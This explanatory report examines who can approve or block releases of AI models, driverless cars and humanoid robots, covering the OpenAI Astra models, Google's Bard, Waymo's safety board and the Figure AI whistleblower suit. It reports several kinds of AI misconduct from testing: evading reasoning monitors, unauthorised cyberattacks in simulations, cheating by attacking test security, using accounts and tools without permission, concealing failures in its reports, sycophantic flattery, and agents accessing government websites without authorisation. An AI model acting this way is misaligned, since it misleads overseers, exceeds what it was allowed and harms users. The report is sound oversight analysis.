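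After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI says only that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by "several weeks". It didn't give the original launch date, so outsiders can't check how much later the model came out.

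OpenAI used the time to strengthen the safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to cheat 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

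OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days. The company kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Some of the evidence for releasing Astra looked weaker within a month. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's risks. It clarified how the cheating test related to Astra's training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson,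 2026) lists some of these attacks, including using fake identities to deceive software developers and sending malicious code to their projects. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found it concerning, because Astra also attacked targets that it described as real.

OpenAI knew before the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI took the trend seriously but released the model anyway. It pointed out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did, and added automatic monitoring wherever customers let the model use outside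 tools. That is a reasonable argument for release, though it relies partly on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade.

Critics also objected that OpenAI had not first updated its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain described Astra's safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need". The campaign gave OpenAI some credit for recognising the problem but argued that a framework updated only after a serious incident wasn't serving its purpose. The criticism seems fair, because anyone inside OpenAI who doubted the safeguards could cite only their own judgement.

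### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 28 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

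Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. If a user asked such a model to fix a fault on a website, it might log into a colleague's account to do so and leave this out of its report.

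The model's persistence made it both useful and risky. Kobie quotes Jain on the need to find a line between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the work gets difficult. A product team and a safety team could draw that line in different places based on the same test results.

Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, unless the SSC stepped in. Jain may have held that delegated power, in which case OpenAI's safety lead could stop a launch. Jain may instead have persuaded Altman, which would make the safety lead an adviser whose advice the chief executive took. Or Jain may have only announced what Altman had already decided, and there may have been no disagreement.

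News reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. According to Jackson, OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model, which helps reconcile the two reports. The decision did not cover every GPT-6.1 model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the price that customers had been paying for a smaller one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

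Some people suspect AI companies of advertising their models' dangers to make the models sound powerful. Jackson expected OpenAI to face that accusation but noted that the cancellation would hurt the company. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to look careful. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Without this pressure, researchers with the same test results might have found it harder to stop the launch.

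Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed it, but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to establish how OpenAI had reached this one. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right call but that a private company shouldn't be the one making it, because its competitors have strong incentives to launch regardless.

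### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model does not seem to have fully solved the honesty problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, a model might report that it has finished a program without mentioning that a key test still fails, which is close to what worried the researchers about GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

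The new model was harder to oversee in some other respects. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also OpenAI's first customer release to meet the High threshold for speeding up AI research. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse, after finding that the model had become easier to trick. Mowshowitz thought similar test scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected the tests to become more misleading as models improved.

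None of this proves that OpenAI lowered its standards to release GPT-6.2. The cancelled model may have been far more deceptive, and GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on tests of longer, independent tasks. But the safety overview for GPT-6.2 compares it with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI fixed in those seven weeks.

Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but it's hard to work out where the bar is. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for being less honest and less likely to stay within its instructions. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported obstacles less candidly than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reasons for cancelling only GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults may have been much larger. Without a published limit for deception, though, the people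 deciding on the next launch can decide for themselves how much is acceptable.

### Launches without a safety review

Journalists, former employees and a court case are the main sources on the launches that went ahead despite concerns. One of the earliest took place in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, but it had not yet reviewed this one.

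Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of them had. The safety board never had to be overruled because nobody had asked for its approval. A company needs a technical barrier as well as a rule, because a required signature can't stop a launch if the product team can reach users without it.

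The episode also shows that a board of directors may be told little. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of the Indian test from an employee who stopped her as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting. In a recorded deposition played at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

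At the same trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert they had hired, testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his testimony doesn't establish that Altman did this. If he did, he wouldn't have needed to override a safety objection, because he had persuaded colleagues that no review was needed.

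### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that April that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended blocking the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to Bloomberg, another employee found that Bard gave advice on scuba diving that would probably lead to serious injury or death. Another called the chatbot "worse than useless" in a message that thousands of colleagues saw, and asked Google not to launch it.

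Accounts differ on what happened to the reviewers' recommendation. The New York Times' sources said that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, removed it from the risk review and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend whether to proceed. By her account, she passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

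Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers had less power than ordinary advisers, since they could list the dangers but not recommend a delay. They lost the right to recommend one because Google classed the launch as an experiment, although the public could sign up to use the product. Gennai also revised the analysis before senior leaders received it, so whether she made it softer or tougher, the people who had tested the product didn't control what the decision-makers read.

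### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose first version was five months old. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit the framework's tests into one week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days, and that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

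OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Washington Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been squeezed. In the system card published that August, OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people as a medium risk, the highest rating the framework then allowed for release. The launch may therefore have complied with the rules even if the late analysis was right.

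None of these accounts describes anyone formally asking OpenAI to stop the launch. The schedule may explain this, since it is hard to object to a product before the test results are in, and the results came in just before the launch or after it. Aghion and Tirole predicted that a boss in a hurry would approve proposals after only a cursory look. At OpenAI, the people who were supposed to give the boss a reason to say no were also rushed.

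### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update had done well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. After the release, users soon noticed that the model flattered them and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

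OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. None of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The company admitted that it had considered holding the update back because of testers' impressions, but had made "the wrong call" by going with positive signals from users instead.

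OpenAI maintained that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had raised a more specific objection than the company's account suggests.

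OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. This could help safety leads considerably, because someone who believes a chatbot will harm lonely users often has only a handful of worrying conversations as evidence, while the product team has data showing that customers are satisfied.

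The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits the promise, since deception was on the list. But the researchers had poor test scores to back them up. It's less clear that OpenAI would stop a launch today because a few experienced testers felt uneasy about it.

### What outsiders can't see

These cases can't show how often safety staff get their way, because companies choose which delays to explain. They have much more reason to announce a hold that makes them look responsible than to announce that a chief executive rejected a recommendation from the safety team. OpenAI told the public about GPT-6.1 Astra on the day the story broke, whereas the Indian Bing test did not become public for well over a year.

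The held launches in the table are mostly more recent than the ones that went ahead. This could mean that AI companies have become more careful as their models have become more dangerous. It could equally be that stories about ignored objections take time to emerge, and some from 2026 may not be public yet.

Some overrides may never become public. A manager can persuade a tester to soften a warning before anyone senior reads it. A safety lead who expects to lose may decide not to object, particularly after seeing what happened to colleagues who objected. Outsiders can also miss successful objections if a company blames a safety delay on technical problems or never announced the planned launch date.

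Some disagreements concern models that have no public launch date. In November 2026, Axios reported that some AI company staff think certain unreleased models should never ship. If their employers agree, the models will stay unreleased and the public may never learn of the objections. If a company does release one, a record of who objected, and on what evidence, would show whether the company took the objections into account.

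## Who approves the release of a robot or a driverless car?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, decides whether a new version of the system may go on the road. Car-safety standards require independent reviewers but let each company choose who gives the final approval. Makers of humanoid robots have less guidance. In September 2026 the international standard for robots that have to keep their balance was still a draft, and it did not cover robots used in homes.

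### From hazard analysis to release

Carmakers and machine builders have long used a procedure called functional safety for products whose electronics could injure someone. The standard IEC 61508 sets out the general version, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

Suppose a carmaker is developing a computer-controlled brake. Its engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, such as the car braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate each hazard on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most dangerous. A driverless car has no driver to correct a fault, so its hazards tend to get higher levels.

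Omnex's training course *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019) explains that engineers use these classes to set safety requirements that reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. One requirement might be that two separate sensors must agree before the car brakes hard. The engineers then test whether the brake meets each requirement, an independent assessor checks their work, and the company releases the brake for production. ISO 26262 requires a record of the release with the name and signature of the person responsible. The standard lets the company choose that person, who could be the safety lead or the head of product.

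The assessor should be involved during development, not only at the end. IEC 61508 requires assessments at set stages of development, so Intertek (2026), a testing company, calls the idea that the assessment is a final audit a common misconception. As with an early release gate, a missing requirement is cheaper to fix while the brake is still being designed.

Functional safety leaves out much of what worries people about AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. BSI, the British standards body, notes in its summary that the standard does not cover how well those systems perform when nothing is broken. A driverless car's sensors, computer and brakes could all work as designed while its software misjudges when a cyclist will turn. Companies that make driverless cars therefore use further standards, including ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without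 a fault and UL 4600 for the overall safety case.

### How independent is the assessor?

ISO 26262 also limits who may check the work. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, says compliance depends on an accepted safety case and, for the higher classes, an assessment "with independence graded by ASILs". For the least demanding reviews, the reviewer only has to be someone other than the person who did the work. A stricter level requires someone from outside the team who reports to a different manager. For class D, the assessor's management, resources and release authority must be independent of the department that did the work.

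The assessor of a class D brake therefore can't work for the executive who decides when the brake ships. This rule addresses the conflict that arises when a safety lead reports to the head of product. If ISO 26262 applied to robot companies, it would also rule out some of their arrangements. For example, 1X's head of robot safety works in hardware engineering, so that person could not be the class D assessor of the department's work.

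Assessors, however independent, advise on the release but don't decide it. They recommend that the company accept the product, accept it with conditions or reject it. But a company that ignored a rejection would find it hard to claim that it had met the standard. ZVEI points out that most contracts for car electronics require compliance, so a supplier that fell short would be in breach of its contract with the customer.

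### What UL 4600 leaves to the company

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a taxi on dry city streets in Phoenix wouldn't justify sending the same taxi onto snowy motorways.

The standard contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. It requires some records, such as a hazard log, but lets companies choose their design process. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard doesn't set pass/fail criteria, acceptable levels of risk or requirements for ethical release decisions. Two companies could in principle both conform while accepting quite different numbers of injuries per million miles.

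A company shows that it conforms to the standard through its own audit and an independent assessment. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the independent assessor may be a company employee. An employee may understand the system better than an outsider, but the company pays their salary and can fire them. A safety lead at such a company would want to know who appoints the assessor and whether anyone outside the team that wants to launch receives the assessor's report.

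### Which changes need approval at Waymo

Waymo has described its release process in three papers by its own staff. The first, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), lists the changes that need a formal decision, including software upgrades, major hardware changes, removing the human safety driver, and any significant expansion of the conditions in which the cars drive, such as the area, speed limits or weather. Removing the safety driver gets the most detailed review. Waymo therefore treats it as a release in its own right, which gives the safety staff a say.

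In each review, the reviewers judge whether the change would create an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". No test can measure that directly, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes the judgement and what evidence they see.

### How Waymo reaches a decision

Suppose Waymo wants its taxis to drive in denser fog than before. It would begin by setting targets, under the process described in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Each method of evaluating the cars has a specialist who oversees it and recommends targets, such as a maximum predicted rate of collisions with pedestrians. A Steering Committee of senior technical and management leaders turns the recommendations into guidance, which the Safety Board approves or changes.

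Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. OpenAI had no published standard of this kind for models at its Critical threshold when it judged Astra's safeguards. But Waymo's paper leaves out the numbers, so readers can't tell how strict the targets are.

The owners then collect evidence from simulations, closed tracks, public roads and cars already in service. They judge the new version on twelve criteria.

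| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car responds to other people's dangerous moves |
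| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and cars that need rescuing |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injuries |
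| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Risks that remain after engineers have tried to reduce them |
| Field safety | New problems that appear while the cars are in service |

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates situations such as another car pulling out in front of the taxi. It compares the result with that of a modeled human driver who is sober and watching the road. Each group of situations has its own minimum score, so good results with other vehicles can't make up for hitting pedestrians on this test.

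Each owner writes a report on the new version and presents it in person at the review. The Steering Committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, so it is harder for a manager to soften a warning before it reaches them, as reportedly happened with Google's Bard.

The Safety Board can approve a release with limits. It might allow driving only in light fog, start with a few cars, restrict the total mileage, or send most of the cars to a city where fog is rare. The expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. If Waymo predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in fog, it would expect 0.1 in 200,000 miles and 10 in 20 million miles. A safety executive who couldn't persuade the board to refuse the release might still persuade it to allow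 only the first 200,000 miles.

### How much is left to judgement?

None of the twelve criteria automatically outranks the others. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) states that missing a stated target would delay approval. The 2025 paper puts more weight on the results as a whole and notes that one failing indicator is seldom the basis for a finding of unreasonable risk. The two accounts are compatible if a missed target leads to an investigation, after which the board can still approve the release. But that would give the board more freedom than a fixed release gate, such as the household-robot company's 1,000 trials without a failed stop.

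Waymo has a good reason to rely on judgement, because crashes are too rare for road tests alone to show whether its cars are safe. By September 2020 its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver. If a car covers a distance without an injury, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three injuries per that distance. Even with a perfect record over 74,000 miles, the true rate could still have been one injury every 25,000 miles, which is far worse than the rate for human drivers. Waymo also had to rely on simulations and over 20 million miles of driving, most of them with a safety driver on board, and someone had to decide how far to trust that evidence.

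A board that relies on judgement can find reasons to discount a bad result when it is under commercial pressure. Waymo's main protection against this is a second group of safety experts, who write the safety case. They didn't develop or carry out the evaluation methods, and they test whether the methods justify the conclusions drawn from them. A third reviewer then checks for bias. But all of these people work for Waymo, so its executives can still overrule them.

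### What happens when people at Waymo disagree?

Waymo escalates safety disagreements to more senior levels. Staff can raise safety concerns through several channels, and a committee from safety, engineering, product, operations and legal examines problems that arise on the road. Issues that need senior management's attention go to the Safety Board. Before a release, any single risk that remains above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an Escalated Issue, which Waymo must review and approve individually and resolve within a set time.

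The 2020 and 2025 papers describe the Safety Board without giving a voting rule or explaining how it records dissent. Suppose the executive from safety thinks the fog release is too dangerous, but the executives from engineering and product want to go ahead. The safety executive could block the release if the board's decisions must be unanimous, but would lose two to one if a majority is enough. The papers' descriptions of the board also don't give Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, a separate power to refuse a release.

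The board, or at least the process, does sometimes stop a deployment. Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote to the 2025 paper that single events have blocked entire deployments and led Waymo to restrict cars already in service. They give no dates or details, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone on the board had wanted to go ahead.

It takes far fewer people to stop cars that are already on the road. Webb and colleagues describe engineers who are on call day and night and can restrict all or part of the fleet. This is close to stop-work authority, and it suits a product that can injure someone within minutes. Grounding the cars at 3 a.m. costs Waymo some fares, but waking three executives for approval first may mean acting too late. This authority also makes a gradual release safer, because engineers can act if the first cars reveal a problem that the board missed.

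Waymo sometimes needs a regulator's approval as well as its own. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion of the conditions in which Waymo could operate, according to a letter included in a Waymo filing with the state's utilities regulator.

### Aurora and other driverless-vehicle companies

Other companies have published parts of their safety arguments. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has put the structure of its safety case online, and Gatik, which makes driverless delivery trucks, has announced a framework for assessing its own. Uber's former self-driving division placed its safety case framework in the public domain in July 2019.

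A detailed safety case may still not show who has release authority. It might include the claim that a truck can stop safely after a tyre bursts and the test results supporting it, but not who decides when those results are good enough. Favarò and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier publications had not specified how a company turns its evidence into a decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes itself as the first paper from any driverless-vehicle company to give this much detail about its safety processes. Waymo has an interest in looking more open than its rivals, but the paper describes three levels of approval, which let an outsider see where a safety objection would go.

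### Which standards cover a humanoid robot?

Suppose the household-robot company gives its robot two legs. Its safety lead would like to show that the robot fails an international standard. Three standards come close to covering such a robot, but none fully does, because of their scopes and publication dates.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Homes | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | No | Published in February 2025 |
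| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Yes | Final draft, awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively keep their balance | No | Draft |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-1, excludes consumer products and places where robots may meet the public, children or untrained adults. That makes sense for factory robots, which work around trained staff and often behind a fence, but it leaves out home robots, which must be safe even when a toddler grabs one by the leg.

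ISO 25785-1 deals with balance, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots elsewhere, ISO points readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a parts supplier that is helping to write ISO 25785-1, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the work stays on schedule, the standard will appear in about mid-2028.

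The simplest safety measure is to cut a robot's power. This usually makes a malfunctioning fixed factory arm safe, but a two-legged robot may lose its balance and fall on someone nearby. Its engineers therefore have to decide whether it should freeze, sit down or step away when something goes wrong, and each choice could injure someone in some situations.

ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a home robot. The first edition dates from 2014, and the second includes requirements based on the conditions in which robots and people touch. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French summary of a guide for industrial buyers, reported on 21 September that the new edition was in the last stage of approval. The advertisement for Intertek's webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, which may have come out since then, or Intertek may be using the expected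 name. In late 2026, the standard written specifically for balancing robots excluded homes, and ISO 13482, which covers them, was written for service robots in general.

Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook balance, untrained users and robots' emotional influence on people. Research may not fill these gaps quickly, because most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social effects. China may write standards faster than ISO. A draft government plan calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

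The same robot can also fall under different standards depending on its job. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter before they talk to a manufacturer. Because the standards depend on the intended use, the manufacturer's head of product has some influence over the safety review. If the launch plan describes the robot as factory equipment, the safety lead will assess it against factory rules, even if the sales team expects customers to use it in hotel lobbies.

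Companies can sell robots before the standards are ready. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from the French workplace safety institute INRS, warns that manufacturers are selling autonomous machines they have declared compliant even though the technology isn't fully mature. Without finished standards, a safety lead who objects to a launch has to rely more on the company's own tests and limits, which the chief executive can change.

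### Could a home-robot company copy Waymo?

A home-robot company could set up owners, a steering committee and a safety board like Waymo's, but it would lack some of the control that Waymo's process depends on. Webb and colleagues point out that Waymo keeps direct control of its cars after release, unlike a company that sells a product to consumers. Waymo can reduce its cars' mileage or take them off the road overnight. A robot maker might be able to switch off a robot remotely, but it can't easily choose which rooms the robot enters or stop a customer from letting children play with it.

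It would also have less evidence. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids for 2025 across all manufacturers. Xinhua reports that China alone had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026. Most manufacturers therefore probably have few robots of any one model in use, and little data on how that model injures people.

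A release gate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the household robot passes 1,000 trials in which a person steps into its path and the arm always stops. By the same calculation as for Waymo's cars, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, if people in a busy home step into the arm's path ten times a day, the arm could fail to stop about once a month. To justify a launch, the safety lead would need many more trials or a second safeguard, such as an arm too weak to hurt anyone.

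### Who signs off at the robot makers?

Job advertisements and product announcements only partly show who can approve a release at a robot company. 1X's advertisement for a head of robot safety doesn't make clear who does. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Someone at Agility still has to decide whether the finished robot and each later software update meet that goal.

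Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation, Le Fil Robotique reports. The publication notes that her recommendations also serve Agility's commercial interests. If policymakers follow this advice, release decisions will stay largely with the companies, and it will matter more who makes them there.

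Carmakers already require their electronics suppliers to comply with ISO 26262 as a condition of their contracts. A business buying humanoid robots for its warehouse from Agility, Boston Dynamics, Figure or Tesla could similarly ask who approves each release, whether that person is also responsible for the launch date, and what happens if the safety lead refuses. A family buying a single robot from 1X has much less bargaining power, even though the robot will be in its home.

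## What has happened when safety staff objected at robotics and driverless-car companies?

In the best-known cases, staff below the chief executive could raise a safety concern but apparently couldn't stop the work. Figure AI's former head of product safety alleges that the company fired him for warning about its robots. Figure denies the allegation. A manager at Uber emailed executives about the company's self-driving cars five days before one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise kept its driverless taxis on the road for three weeks after one dragged a woman along a street in 2023. Waymo's engineers have the power to take cars off the road, but the company paused freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 only after California had banned them.

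### What Figure hired its head of product safety to do

Figure AI is a Californian company that makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. In August 2024 it offered a job to Robert Gruendel, who had worked in robot safety for more than 20 years, including at Amazon. According to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Figure's executives told him that safety was a top priority. He officially started on 7 October as principal robotic safety engineer and later described himself as head of product safety.

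Gruendel sued Figure in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Most public information about his time at the company comes from his complaint, which gives his side of the dispute.

Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his claim that Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, then approved a safety plan he had drawn up but told him they disliked written product requirements. He says he replied that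 this was abnormal in machinery safety.

A safety lead depends on written requirements as much as an assessor of car brakes does. If no written requirement limits how hard a robot may hit someone, a safety lead who thinks it hits too hard can offer only an opinion.

Gruendel seems to have reported to Adcock, the chief executive. The source for this is a summary of the complaint that Pascal published in *The complaint alleges that Gruendel was recruited to lead Figure's product-safety program*. The summary is weak evidence because ChatGPT wrote it, but Gruendel did have regular safety meetings with Adcock. A direct line to the chief executive is one of the stronger positions a safety lead can have. However, the meetings allegedly went from weekly to fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, which would have made this access less useful. If Gruendel discovered a hazard the day after a quarterly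 meeting, the next meeting could be three months away.

### The impact tests and the refrigerator

In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard Figure's second humanoid model, the F.02, could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and that its impacts measured 20 times the pain threshold. He also calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The skull calculation is the more alarming result, but it is Gruendel's own estimate, and Figure could challenge his method. The comparison with pain is harder to interpret. According to Pascal's summary, the pain threshold comes from ISO 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people. Pain begins well below the force that causes lasting injury, so a blow at 20 times the threshold could cause anything from a bad bruise to a broken bone, depending on where it lands.

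Neither result shows how often a robot would hit someone. A very strong robot might still be acceptable if it reliably stopped when a person came near. Gruendel's evidence on this point consists of near misses. In one, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee who was standing next to the robot. According to the complaint, the blow left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. Robotics & Automation News put the depth at three-quarters of an inch and attributed this to the news site Futurism, but Landymore's Futurism article, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, quotes the quarter-inch figure from the complaint.

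In another alleged incident, a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel worried that other near misses were going unrecorded, so he created an anonymous survey for workers to report them. Some employees went to him directly instead. When a company has few robots and has had few injuries so far, such reports are among the best evidence of what might go wrong in customers' homes.

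Gruendel alleges that he sent Adcock a message warning that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury on humans" and got no reply. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots". He also pressed for an emergency stop button that workers could use to halt a malfunctioning robot. Figure allegedly cooperated at first, then largely abandoned the effort and cancelled the work to certify the button. In August, Gruendel discovered that the F.02 had lost another safety feature, allegedly because Edelberg "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it.

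### The safety plan that investors saw

Figure was also planning to put its robots in homes. Gruendel says that in early 2025 Adcock asked him what this would take. Gruendel thought the robots were too powerful, couldn't reliably detect people nearby, and hadn't completed the safety certification they needed to work fully autonomously. He wrote a second plan, published it internally and held a meeting about it, which Adcock missed. Gruendel then sent Adcock a shorter version and, he alleges, got no reply.

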